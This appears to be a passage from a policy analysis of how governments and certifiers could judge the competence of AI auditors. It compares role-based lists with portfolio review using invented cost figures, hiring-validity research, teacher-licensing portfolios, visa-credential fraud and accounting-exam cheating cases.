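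California's privacy regulator has proposed rules for audits of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The audit team would need demonstrated competence in the relevant data systems, and an executive of the broker would have to certify a statement about the auditors' qualifications under penalty of perjury, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026). This would give the broker a strong reason to ask for evidence of those qualifications. The approach would probably work less well for AI safety, because data-broker audits concern a fairly narrow task, deleting people's data on request, while few executives could judge whether someone is able to test a model for biological risks.

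| Rule | How it deals with competence | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, registration | Auditors state any certifications they hold | Disclosure |
| AB 1405, audit teams | The team must have the necessary skills between them | Undefined |
| AB 1405, accountants | An accountancy licence counts, if its holder follows the profession's rules | List |
| SB 813 | The agency considers whether staff have sufficient expertise | Individual review of the organisation, with the standard undefined so far |
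| California's November proposal | The state could revoke a licence for lack of expertise | Individual review of the organisation, with the standard undefined |
| EU Code of Practice | Suggested qualifications, publications and experience, or their equivalent | List with an equivalence route |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifying organisation sets criteria and checks its auditors | Individual review by the employer |
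| Malta's systems auditors | The authority judges the team's combined expertise | Individual review of the team |
| Draft data-broker rules | The team must have demonstrated competence | Undefined, with a sworn statement by the client |

None of these rules requires a personal certificate, but one could be useful under most of them. An AI auditor could mention it in California's registry, and an organisation could cite it in an application for designation. How much it helped would depend on whether the official reading the application knew what the holder had done to earn it.

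### Would state schemes fragment the standards?

If every US state writes its own rules, an evaluator may count as an expert in one state but not another. Suppose a non-profit with eight staff wants to work in three states. The first requires only disclosure, the second requires two years as an auditor, and the third reviews each person's past reports. The non-profit might have to prepare three applications and keep different people on each project. A large accounting firm could manage this much more easily, so the rules might push out small organisations that have few commercial ties to developers.

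Fragmentation within the United States could also make international agreement harder. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said an international framework for evaluating commercial AI would be very difficult to create without a US framework first.

SB 813 partly addresses this objection. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards as far as practicable and structure its requirements to avoid duplicate work. For example, it should let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements if those audits also satisfy SB 813. Mondaq suggests that audits under ISO/IEC 42001 could qualify after a check for gaps. AB 1405 likewise directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist.

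Supporters can also point out that there was no national scheme to wait for. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework as a minimum, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that a bill called the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that passing rules in one place makes them easier to pass elsewhere.

The reply is more convincing for audits than for auditors. Two states can accept the same audit report if it covers what both require, but they can't easily agree on who is an expert without an established standard of expertise to adopt. If California aligns its criteria with the older audit professions, it may end up with something like ISACA's list of earlier credentials, with the same gaps. Every state could then adopt that rule and exclude the same capable people.

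SB 813 already requires the California agency to publish its criteria. The agency could improve consistency by also publishing anonymised summaries of the staff experience it accepts and rejects. Other states could then see how it interprets "sufficient technical expertise" and follow the same approach, and applicants could find out what evidence they need before they apply.

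## Cost and accuracy of the two rules

The numbers in this example are invented. A certifier gets 1,000 applications from AI auditors in a year, and 300 of the applicants are competent. Checking an application against a role list takes half an hour, including chasing missing letters from employers. Reviewing an applicant's record takes assessors 12 hours. Using the list, the certifier accepts 60% of the competent applicants and 20% of the others, compared with 80% and 10% when it reviews records.

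| | Role list | Portfolio review |
|---|---|---|
| Competent applicants certified | 180 | 240 |
| Other applicants certified | 140 | 70 |
| Certificates issued | 320 | 310 |
| Share of holders who are competent | 56% | 77% |
| Competent applicants rejected | 120 | 60 |
| Staff time | 500 hours | 12,000 hours |

Reviewing individual records halves mistakes, from 260 to 130. It takes 11,500 more hours, or about 88 hours for each mistake it avoids. The extra time may be justified if a bad auditor would otherwise approve a hiring tool that screens a million people, but probably not if most certificate holders only help with routine paperwork.

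One clerk could finish the list checks in about three months, while the reviews would keep seven experts busy all year. In that time, the experts could instead do about 50 evaluations of AI systems at 240 hours each.

### How the result depends on who applies

The share of certificate holders who are competent depends on three numbers. Call the competent share of applicants p, the share of competent applicants that the rule accepts a, and the share of other applicants that it accepts b. Then:

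competent share of holders = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

For the list, this is (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.18 / 0.32, which is 56%.

A quicker way to compare the rules is to divide a by b. Competent applicants are three times as likely as incompetent ones to be accepted under the list, and eight times as likely under review. Since there are 3 competent applicants for every 7 others, the list results in 9 competent holders for every 7 others, and review results in 24 for every 7. Halving b improves this ratio as much as doubling a. Review already accepts 80% of competent applicants, so any further improvement would have to come mostly from rejecting more of the others.

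The next table keeps the acceptance rates the same and changes only who applies.

| Competent share of applicants | Competent share of holders: list | Competent share of holders: review | Competent applicants rejected, per 1,000 applications: list | Competent applicants rejected, per 1,000 applications: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 47% | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | 56% | 77% | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 75% | 89% | 200 | 100 |
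| 80% | 92% | 97% | 320 | 160 |

If only 10% of applicants are competent, most certificates go to people who are not competent, even under review of individual records. If 80% are competent, the two rules produce holders of similar quality, but the role list turns away 320 competent people. A certifier that checked only its holders' work would miss that difference.

The mix of applicants can also change while the rule stays the same. If a government started to require the certificate for well-paid work, more people with little relevant skill would probably apply, and a smaller share of certificate holders would be competent.

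### What past experience predicts

To use the formula, a certifier needs realistic acceptance rates. It could estimate them by applying both rules to the same 200 people, letting all of them do some supervised audits, and asking experts to judge those audits without knowing which rule had accepted whom. The studies described below come from hiring and teaching, where researchers have had many more people to follow, and none of them does this for AI auditors.

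In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) pooled 81 independent samples of workers to find out whether people's experience before joining an organisation predicted what happened after they joined. They measured this with correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

The correlation between earlier experience and job performance was .06, based on 44 samples with 11,785 workers. It was .11 for performance in training and .00 for staff turnover. The correlation with job performance was only slightly higher, at .07, when the measure covered experience with tasks, jobs or occupations relevant to the current position, as a certifier's might.

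In a blog post for the London School of Economics, the same researchers suggest some reasons. Most measures of experience record that someone held a job but not how well they did it. The same job title can involve quite different work in different organisations, and skills learned in one don't always transfer to another. These reasons probably apply at least as strongly to AI auditing, where job titles are less settled than in most occupations.

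The size of the correlation may not carry over as well. The studies compared more and less experienced workers whom an employer had already hired, so they provide little evidence about applicants whom every employer would have rejected. A role list is partly meant to exclude such applicants, so two years of auditing could be a useful minimum even if the eighth year adds almost nothing. The jobs studied were also mostly unlike AI auditing, since the studies go back about 60 years, according to Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance*.

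Van Iddekinge and colleagues found two exceptions, both based on few studies. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, and experience with particular tasks predicted how well people did in training. The first exception may matter for auditors, who start with an unfamiliar company on each assignment. The second gives some support to counting hours of audit work, as PECB does, rather than years in a field.

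These findings apply less to ISACA's list, because the CISA credential also requires an exam, which might predict performance even when years of work don't.

### Interviews and samples of work

Portfolio review has been studied less, but parts of it resemble methods that employers use. Assessors question the applicant, as in a job interview, and look at work she has produced, which is somewhat like a work sample test.

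Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined decades of research on hiring methods and concluded that earlier summaries had overestimated the validity of many of them because of a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its staff's scores vary less than its applicants' scores, which makes the test look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards.

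That adjustment makes sense for studies that test applicants and follow the ones who get hired. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and had usually been hired by some other method. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores would, so a large adjustment inflates the result. The estimate for work sample tests fell from .54 to .33 after revision.

The revised figures below come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives a cautious estimate that a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

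| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample test | .33 | .21 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .07 | −.07 |

The figure for experience isn't independent confirmation of the earlier result, because it draws on Van Iddekinge and colleagues' data.

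In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and marks the answers against a guide, while an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. The gap between them is probably the most useful finding here for a certifier. Assessors who chat with an applicant about her reports may learn little more than they would from her CV. Asking every applicant the same questions, such as how she chose her sample size and what would have changed her conclusion, gives them a better chance of telling strong applicants from weak ones.

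Even for structured interviews, the correlation with performance ranges from .18 to .66 across the middle 80% of settings. Sackett and colleagues suggest that some of this variation comes from how carefully organisations design their methods and train their assessors. They cite older research on assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates do several exercises. Ratings predicted performance better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers than when they included only one group. An AI certifier might similarly pair a technical expert with someone trained in assessing people, though it shouldn't expect a benefit of the same size.

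Oh, Le and Roth dispute the revised figures, arguing that the correction can matter even in studies of existing staff. Sackett and colleagues accept this, but say it would matter only if employers had hired a very small share of applicants using a method that closely resembled the one under study. If the critics are right, the real correlations are higher than those in the table, but only a very large correction would bring the correlation for years of experience close to that for structured interviews.

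The comparison with portfolio review is also loose because a work sample test gives everyone the same task, whereas applicants choose different work for their portfolios. The tests also measure what people can do when they know someone is watching, which Sackett and colleagues call maximum performance and distinguish from typical performance over a long period. Clients depend on an auditor's typical performance, including months into an audit when the developer has stopped responding. An applicant's best three reports are closer to her maximum, which is another reason for assessors to pick an extra report at random.

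The methods also differ in fairness. In the US data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, the average gap between white and Black people was .23 standard deviations for structured interviews, .49 for years of experience and .67 for work sample tests. A rule based on years can therefore exclude more Black applicants, even though years of experience barely predict job performance. A practical exam predicts performance better but may produce a larger gap. These figures may not hold for AI auditors, so a certifier should compare pass rates across groups in its own scheme.

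### How optimistic is the invented example?

A rough calculation shows what these correlations would mean for the 1,000 applicants if scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and the 300 best performers count as competent. The certifier ranks all the applicants by one method and certifies the top 310.

| How the certifier ranks applicants | Correlation | Competent people among 310 holders |
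|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 93 (30%) |
| Years of experience | .07 | about 102 (33%) |
| Work sample test | .33 | about 136 (44%) |
| Structured interview | .42 | about 148 (48%) |

Both rules do much better in the invented example. For 56% of holders to be competent, the list would need a correlation of about .6 with performance. Review would need about .9 to reach 77%, and no single method in the research comes close to that. Sackett and colleagues calculated a correlation of .61 for a combination of six methods, including interviews and tests of reasoning, but even that would leave fewer than 60% of holders competent.

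Review therefore probably has a smaller advantage than the example suggests. If review did as well as a structured interview, and the list did no better than years of experience, review would replace about 46 incompetent holders with competent ones. This would take 11,500 extra hours, or 250 for each replacement.

The calculation may understate the accuracy of both rules. A supervisor's rating of overall performance depends on effort, teamwork and luck as well as competence, so it's harder to predict than whether a person can do a particular kind of audit. Applicants for a certificate may also differ more than applicants for the same job, which would make them easier to tell apart. Review could benefit more from these differences than the list, for example if a reviewer notices that an applicant with ten years in audit has never looked at a model's outputs. But a certifier that claims its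 reviewers are right about nearly everyone should have to show evidence.

### When assessors disagree

Inter-rater reliability limits how accurate a review can be, because if two assessors reach different decisions about the same file, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose two assessors each read the same 20 files. They pass the same 12 applicants and fail the same 2. Each also passes 3 applicants whom the other fails, so they agree on 14 of the 20 files, or 70%.

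But each assessor passed 15 of the 20. If both had ignored the files and passed 75% of applicants at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time on average (0.75 × 0.75 for a double pass, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for a double fail). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these assessors agree only a little more often than they would by chance. At the same rate of disagreement, about 300 of 1,000 applicants would get a result that depended on who read their file.

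A longer file gives assessors a fuller picture of the applicant but also more to disagree about, so more evidence doesn't necessarily help. One assessor may admire a difficult test in one report while another worries about a careless conclusion in a different one. Clear marking guides reduce this disagreement but can't remove it.

### How reliably can assessors score a teacher's portfolio?

Many US states have required trainee teachers to pass a portfolio assessment, the edTPA, before getting a licence. Candidates submit lesson plans, a video of themselves teaching and a written analysis of their work. Scorers mark the portfolio on about 15 scales, each from 1 to 5.

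Drew Gitomer of Rutgers University and his colleagues analysed edTPA scores from 2013 to 2018, according to *Researchers*, an Education Week article (Will, 2019). One person usually scored a candidate's whole portfolio. A second person also scored about 10% of portfolios so that the organisers could measure reliability.

The edTPA's published reliability was high, but Gitomer said this was because it used its own version of kappa, which counted two scores as agreeing if they were no more than one point apart. This definition is so generous that two scorers picking 2, 3 or 4 at random would agree 78% of the time.

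One-point differences between scorers on individual scales can decide whether a candidate passes. In Gitomer's example, one scorer gives a candidate 3 on every scale and another gives her 2 on half of them. The edTPA would treat the scorers as agreeing on every scale. On 15 scales, the first scorer's total is 45 and the second's is 37 or 38. Pass marks usually ranged from 35 to 42 (Chung and Zou, 2023, *Teacher Licensing, Teacher Supply, and Student Achievement*). The candidate would pass with either scorer in the most lenient states, but in the strictest ones her licence would depend on which scorer read her portfolio.

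The edTPA's developers at Stanford University and Pearson, the company that runs it, rejected the criticism, saying that the assessment met technical standards and that its nationwide use had produced substantial evidence of its quality. Gitomer and two co-authors wrote in Kappan, an education magazine, that the developers also accused him of a conflict of interest because he had worked for a rival testing organisation. That job had ended eight years before the study came out.

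The Kappan article found the edTPA's raw agreement figures quite normal for this kind of assessment, in which scorers often disagree. It objected to the much higher reliability that the developers reported on the basis of those figures. When its authors contacted the experts listed as the edTPA's technical advisers, most said they hadn't known they were on the list. The article says its criticism isn't aimed at portfolio assessment in general.

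The criticism of how the edTPA reports agreement also applies well to AI auditing, because it doesn't depend on what the portfolio contains. A certifier should publish how often two assessors give exactly the same mark and, more importantly for applicants, how often they reach the same pass or fail decision. Someone outside the organisation should check the figures. Kappan describes state officials who lacked the resources for a thorough technical review and had little to rely on except the developers' own claims. A California official reading about a new AI certificate could easily be in the same position.

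Assessors of AI auditors could well agree with each other less than scorers of teaching portfolios do, at least at first. Teaching portfolios follow a standard format and their scorers have detailed guides, while one AI auditor might submit a bias audit of a hiring tool and another a review of a company's safety policy.

Having two people read every file improves reliability but accounts for much of the assessment time. Suppose the 12 hours in the invented example include five hours for each of two assessors and two hours for checks and the final decision. Using one assessor, with a second for a random 10% of files, would reduce the total from 12,000 hours to 7,500. The certifier could use the random sample to measure how reliable its assessors were, but the result for 90% of applicants would still depend on one person's opinion.

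Giving a second reading to everyone near the pass mark might be better. If they made up 30% of applicants, the total would be 8,500 hours. The certifier should also keep a small random sample, because an assessor who is far too generous will mark weak applicants well above the pass mark.

### What happened to teachers and their pupils

To find out whether the edTPA picks out better teachers, researchers have looked at pupils' test results.

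Will describes a 2016 study of the edTPA, a portfolio assessment for teachers. Teachers who passed on their first attempt tended to raise their pupils' reading scores more in their first year than teachers who didn't, but the study found no such relationship in maths. Passing the portfolio was therefore some evidence of skill in teaching reading, but not maths.

Chung and Zou studied the effect of making the assessment compulsory. By 2018, eight states accepted only the edTPA as their teaching assessment for a first licence. These states had introduced it at different times, so Chung and Zou could compare changes there with changes elsewhere over the same years. They found no evidence that pupils' scores improved, and their results ruled out a gain as small as 0.038 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to between the 51st and 52nd.

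In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Chung and Zou estimated that the number of graduates from teacher-training programmes fell by 9.15% to 11.3% between 2011 and 2019. Most of the drop was in undergraduate programmes, less selective universities and universities with many minority students. New teachers who had completed the edTPA portfolio also reported feeling less prepared, which fits complaints that it took time away from classroom practice.

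This is fairly strong evidence about the policy, but it doesn't show that assessors can't recognise good work. Average pass rates ranged from 72% to 93%, and candidates could retake the assessment, so it probably screened out few people. The states had already required other tests, so the studies don't compare a portfolio with no check at all. And if some capable trainees gave up because of the cost or workload, losing them could have cancelled out a real benefit from rejecting weak ones.

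The portfolio format may not be the main reason for the drop in numbers either. In *Teacher Shortages*, Law and Marks (2026) found that when testing standards for US teachers became tougher, fewer people enrolled in teacher training, fewer graduated and states issued fewer new licences. They found little evidence that pupils did better. A demanding practical exam for red-teamers might also put people off.

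A trainee teacher can't work in most state schools without a licence, so one who won't do the portfolio may leave teaching altogether. An AI researcher who dislikes the certification process can usually keep testing models without a certificate, so the public would lose her skills only if a law or a large client required one.

New Jersey stopped requiring the edTPA in 2022 and let teacher training programmes assess their own students. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *How Changes in Teacher Assessment Policy Impact Validity Considerations* (2025) reports that almost all the programmes then reduced the amount of writing required, because staff thought the edTPA had measured how well people wrote about teaching. This is less of a problem for AI auditors' portfolios, since writing clear reports is part of the job. It could still be a problem for red-teamers, some of whom are much better at breaking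 a model than at describing how they did it.

The programmes also gave students more feedback and often had several people evaluate each result, but they used very few formal checks on the quality of scores. That may be fine when the purpose is to help someone improve, but a certificate that strangers will rely on needs those checks.

### Finding enough assessors

A certifier that can afford 12,000 hours of review may still not find enough reviewers, because few experts want to assess portfolios full time. If each expert gave 60 hours a year, the certifier would need 200.

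There is plenty of other demand for their time. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine existing audit regimes, in areas such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance, and suggested that public bodies in the EU or the US might each need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They call their estimate a rough first approximation, and it doesn't show how many people can already do the work.

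*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists adding audit providers quickly without lowering quality as one of the field's most urgent challenges. Certification by review could slow that growth in the short term, because experts would spend time reviewing applicants instead of auditing. It could speed growth later if clients found it easier to trust newcomers and if newly certified people became assessors themselves.

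The shortage is worse in specialised areas. A certifier with 200 assessors might have only eight who can judge a portfolio on biological risks.

Many of those eight will know the applicant. They may have worked with her or co-written a paper with her, or they may compete with her for contracts. Others may work for a developer whose model she criticised. The people who write about how to run the field often work in it too. For example, Brundage's co-authors include staff of two evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. Such ties are hard to avoid, since a panel without them would have trouble judging the work.

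Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between AI companies and audit roles. A certifier could apply the same rules to its assessors, for example by excluding anyone who in the past two years had worked with the applicant or for a developer in her portfolio. But strict rules shrink the pool of assessors. If they exclude five of the eight biology assessors and two of the remaining three review the file, only one is left if the applicant appeals and asks for two new readers.

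Possible remedies include borrowing assessors from other countries and pairing a biologist from outside AI with an AI evaluator from another specialism. The biologist could judge whether the dangerous answers were accurate, and the evaluator could judge the test design. Since neither could judge the whole file, they would need to mark it separately and then discuss it.

A role list avoids most of these problems because it needs experts only occasionally, to decide what belongs on it. Those experts may also have conflicts of interest, such as wanting to favour the credentials they hold, but outsiders can at least see the result when the list is published.

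### Delays, fees and appeals

A shortage of assessors soon creates a backlog. If the certifier in the example has only 10,000 assessor hours a year, it can review about 830 of its 1,000 annual applicants. After three years, 500 people will be waiting, and a new applicant will wait about seven months for an assessor to start reviewing her file. By then, some of her evidence may concern models that are no longer in use.

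Reviewing individual records also costs more than checking for listed roles. At an assumed $100 an hour for experts, a 12-hour review costs $1,200 per applicant, while half an hour of a clerk's time at $40 an hour costs $20. The Cyber Scheme charges £775 for a UK security title, which suggests that real schemes can keep the fee lower, though that scheme tests most technical skills in a separate exam. A certifier could charge less to applicants who have no employer to pay for them if clients or a government made up the difference.

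Higher fees matter for accuracy because the people they deter never apply and so don't appear in the figures. The edTPA cost $300, about twice the price of a common written alternative, and retakes cost another $100 to $300. Chung and Zou cite research in which candidates who were already short of money found the costs a significant burden. The months of work probably put others off.

In the invented example, review certifies 240 competent people and the list certifies 180. If the fee or workload of review kept a quarter of the competent applicants away, review would also certify 180. The people it certified would still be better on average than those certified by the list, as long as incompetent applicants stayed away at the same rate. But competent applicants might stay away more, since the best people often have the most other work and the least need for a certificate.

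Appeals add little to the total hours. Review rejects 690 applicants in the example. If one in ten appeals and two new assessors spend five hours each on the file, that adds 690 hours to the 12,000. An appeal under the list might take a clerk another half hour. For review, it is harder to find new assessors who have no ties to the applicant and don't know what the first pair decided, and this may be impossible in a specialism with eight experts.

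## How each rule can be gamed

The invented example assumes a rule's acceptance rates stay the same however people behave. But once a certificate is worth money, some people will try to get it without the competence it stands for. Applicants want it to find work, and their employers want certified staff to name in bids for contracts. The certifier earns fees from every applicant and may earn more by being lenient.

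A check on one of these three often relies on another being honest. For example, asking an employer to confirm an applicant's hours is a good way for a certifier to check them, unless the employer also wants her to pass.

### Titles, postings and hours

The easiest way to game a role list is to rename a job. Suppose a scheme accepts two years as an "AI auditor". A consulting firm could give that title to 40 analysts who write sales presentations, and two years later all 40 would qualify, with truthful letters from the firm confirming their titles.

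In a nominal posting, the job exists only on paper. An employer might add someone to an audit team's staff list while she keeps doing other work. Business Today (2026) describes a similar US immigration fraud, in which two men filed visa petitions between June 2020 and January 2023 for jobs that didn't exist. One was chief information officer of a University of California division, and his title made the petitions credible even though he couldn't hire such workers without senior leaders' approval. A certifier could be misled in the same way if it accepts a letter because of the signatory's job title.

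Hours are easy to inflate a little at a time. Someone who has done 100 audit sessions of 2.2 hours each has 220 hours of experience. If she rounds each session up to three hours, she has the 300 that PECB requires for a Lead Auditor. Her manager probably won't remember how long each session lasted.

Professional bodies and training companies can also lobby a certifier to list their members' roles or their own courses. Lobbying is legal and sometimes justified. Security testers, for example, could make a good case for adding their work to ISACA's list. But independent researchers seldom have anyone to lobby for them, so the list may come to favour the best-organised groups. A certifier can reduce this risk by publishing each request with its reasons for accepting or refusing it.

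People can also create an organisation to match an entry on a list. The EB-1A is a US visa for people of "extraordinary ability", and membership of a professional association is one of its ten listed criteria. According to a CBS News investigation, *Demand for high-achiever visas fuels a pay-to-play industry for scientific research*, a few customers of a company that coaches visa applicants set up their own association of IT professionals. The company's owner said he agreed to be chairman so that the association would have a US citizen as its leader on paper. Companies also make offers to existing associations. NAASE, an association for sales engineers, says it broke off talks about group memberships with a company that turned out to sell "EB‑1A profile building".

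### Buying a record

A job title alone won't get an applicant through a portfolio review, but she can buy evidence for her file. The market serving EB-1A applicants shows what is available. The prices below come from CBS News and the Indian news site ThePrint.

| What is for sale | Reported price | What it could look like in an AI auditor's portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth place on the author list of a computer science paper | $500 | A published evaluation |
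| A citation in someone else's paper | $500 | A method that other people use |
| A guaranteed award | About $800 | Recognition from the profession |
| A "profile-building" programme | About $10,000 | Several of these together |
| Full service, from application to visa | $10,000 to $30,000 | A complete application |

In a recorded phone call, a seller offered authorship of a paper for $500 to a software engineer posing as a customer. The seller said he had been working on the paper for four or five months and would add the engineer at the last stage. He later denied offering to sell authorship and told CBS News that the money was for a conference fee. A conference co-sponsored by the IEEE, a respected engineering institute, accepted a paper with the same title, so assessors can't rely on a well-known sponsor to rule out bought authorship.

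Reese Richardson, who studies academic fraud, told CBS News that some people wait until a journal has accepted a paper and then ask the journal to add authors. A certifier could look for this by comparing the published author list with the one on an earlier draft. Some late additions are honest, though, such as when a colleague has run extra tests that a reviewer asked for.

Awards and judging posts can support each other. ThePrint reports that people who paid for an award could also serve on the panel that judged it. Global Talent PR (2026), a more respectable service, advertises a "judging package" in which it ranks suitable panels for a client and writes applications to four of them. The advert shows that people can buy help with getting these posts, but it isn't evidence of fraud, since the company says it favours panels that choose judges for their professional standing.

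In *The Credibility Problem in Extraordinary Ability Cases* (2026), immigration lawyers Mehta and Chowdhary say that a fee doesn't by itself make evidence bad, because some reputable awards charge one. They ask whether the evidence reflects independent recognition or whether someone produced it mainly to satisfy a criterion. An assessor who sees an AI safety prize in a file should therefore find out who chose the winner and how many people entered.

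Two red-teamers can easily game a reference requirement by agreeing to praise each other, and a certifier that reads their files months apart may not notice. The certifier could record who vouches for whom and look for pairs, although in a specialism with 20 people some pairs will have vouched for each other honestly.

AI makes written evidence easier to produce. Mehta and Chowdhary warn that it can generate polished letters with little substance. An applicant could use it to write a convincing report on tests that nobody ran. Assessors can ask for the code and raw results, but AI can invent those too. A more difficult case is an applicant who has an AI agent carry out a real evaluation and submits its work as her own. Repeating the tests would confirm the results, but they would show little about what she can do.

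Assessors may favour people they know, even without bribery. Two assessors who trained at the same company may think of its methods as good practice and mark down anyone who works differently. Deliberate abuse happens in academic publishing, where researchers found that a small group of dishonest editors at reputable journals could accept "pretty much anything", as one of the researchers told CBS News. A corrupt assessor could do more damage than a forged report because she could pass dozens of applicants.

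### The visa's two steps

The EB-1A combines a list with a judgement. Under the US immigration agency's policy manual (USCIS, 2025), an officer first decides which of the applicant's evidence meets the listed criteria. These include awards, scholarly articles, judging other people's work and a high salary. The applicant must meet at least three of the ten criteria or have a single major international achievement, as the court in *Nagaiah v. Seng* explained. The officer then considers all the evidence together and decides whether the applicant is among the small percentage at the very top of her field.

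Suppose an applicant has an award she paid for, an article in a journal that publishes almost anything and a place on a friend's judging panel. An officer who only counted might credit her with meeting three criteria. At the second step, the officer can notice that nobody seems to know her work except the people behind these credentials.

The second step works less well against a consistently faked record, such as a paper, citations to it and an award for it, all bought from one broker. CBS News found at least seven successful visa applicants who had been through the same coaching programme and held the same award. Immigration lawyers said anyone who paid a fee could easily get the award, though its website describes rigorous judging. The coaching company says it doesn't sell or require any particular award. Some of the seven may well have deserved their visas for other reasons, but the award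 evidently didn't stop officers from approving them.

The second step can also lead to more false rejections. Officers approved 75% of EB-1A petitions near the end of Joe Biden's presidency and 32% by mid-2026, according to Raw Story's *Melania's 'extraordinary ability' visa now rejecting actual geniuses under Trump* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Lawyers say officers increasingly use the second step to refuse people who meet the formal criteria. Financial Express' *USCIS using 'presentation failures' to deny more EB-1A petitions, says immigration attorney* reports that one lawyer, Kevin Andrews, says officers may count a recent membership at the first step and then call it too recent to show lasting recognition.

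These lawyers represent the applicants, and the approval rate doesn't show how many of the people refused were good enough. Finn Reynolds of Lawfully, an immigration data firm, attributes about half of the rise in refusals to tougher scrutiny and the other half to a surge in weak applications that were based on templates or written by AI. In one widely quoted case, a technology entrepreneur's lawyer said his client had raised more than $60 million, but officers found that he met none of the criteria. He may therefore have been refused at the first step, which suggests that counting the criteria an applicant meets also takes judgement.

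Gaming may also have hurt honest applicants. Melissa Warburton, a lawyer who used to work at USCIS, told CBS News that the vast majority of EB-1A applicants aren't fraudulent, but all applicants now face more suspicion. Some law practices have stopped taking EB-1A cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category*.

A court has also ruled that USCIS adopted the second step unlawfully, according to The Insightful Immigration Blog. The case, *Anahita Mukherji vs. Loren K* (2026), concerned a journalist whose petition the agency had refused, and the government has appealed. A private certifier works under different law, but it would be wise to include any overall judgement step in its published rules from the start, because applicants who meet every listed requirement will otherwise expect to pass.

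US visas are only partly comparable to AI auditing certificates. A visa can change someone's life, so people will pay far more for it than for a new certificate. Immigration officers also deal with every field from physics to sport, whereas an AI certifier's assessors should know the work. These assessors should find it easier to spot a worthless award, but they are also more likely to know the applicant.

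### When auditors share exam answers

Exams don't depend on an applicant's account of her past, but candidates can share answers. In 2022 the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $100 million, the largest penalty the US Securities and Exchange Commission had ever imposed on an audit firm, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022). EY admitted its staff had cheated over several years on the ethics part of the exams for US accountants and on courses they needed to keep their licences. Almost 50 employees shared answers to the ethics exam between 2017 and 2021, and hundreds more cheated on the courses, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters* (2022).

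EY also misled the SEC's investigators by telling them that it had no current problem with cheating, although it had already received a report of possible cheating on an ethics exam. It didn't correct this statement even after its own investigation confirmed the cheating.

In April 2024, the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for cheating on internal training tests. More than 500 of the firm's professionals had cheated between October 2017 and December 2022, according to Ho, in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*. Some of the tests covered professional ethics and independence. Those who cheated included the head of assurance, whom the regulator fined $150,000 and permanently barred from working for the firms it oversees.

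The PCAOB (2024) found that KPMG Netherlands knew by June 2020 about answer sharing at a service centre it used, but did almost nothing to investigate its own staff until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022. The firm then told the regulator that it had known nothing before the whistleblower's report. Members of the two boards that reviewed this statement had shared answers themselves. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

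By April 2024 the PCAOB had penalised nine firms in three years over the sharing of answers on internal tests. Bloomberg Law reports that at Deloitte's firm in the Philippines, the partner in charge of digital learning gave answers to audit partners.

The EY and KPMG cases are good evidence against leaving tests to employers, even employers whose business is checking other companies' records. They don't show that these auditors were bad at auditing, because busy people may cheat on a test they could have passed. The KPMG tests were especially easy to share, since the employer ran them and colleagues took the same courses. An AI certifier that supervises its own exam and changes the questions should have less cheating.

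### When certifiers compete for fees

Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, predicted that more organisations would start certifying AI auditors and that some might lower their standards to offer cheaper and faster certificates. The first part has come true, with newer certificates from ISACA, PECB and EC-Council. They give no figures on whether standards have fallen, so the second part remains unconfirmed.

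The argument is easy to illustrate. Suppose two certifiers each charge $500 per attempt. The strict one accepts 80% of competent applicants and 10% of the others, and the lenient one accepts 90% and 40%. If applicants keep trying until they pass, and each attempt is independent, they will spend on average:

| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Competent applicant | $625 | $556 |
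| Other applicant | $5,000 | $1,250 |

A competent applicant has little reason to care which certifier she uses, but an incompetent one saves $3,750 by choosing the lenient certifier. If clients can't tell the two certificates apart, the strict certifier loses fees and gains nothing. If clients can distinguish them, competition may favor the strict certifier, because good auditors will want the certificate that weak ones can't get.

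Faveri and colleagues propose that governments set minimum requirements for training and credentialing. This would help against the worst certificates. For example, requiring a supervised exam would rule out certifiers that sell certificates after an online quiz. But certifiers could meet many minimum rules with little effort. They might fill 40 hours of required training with videos that nobody watches, or set a very low pass mark for a compulsory exam.

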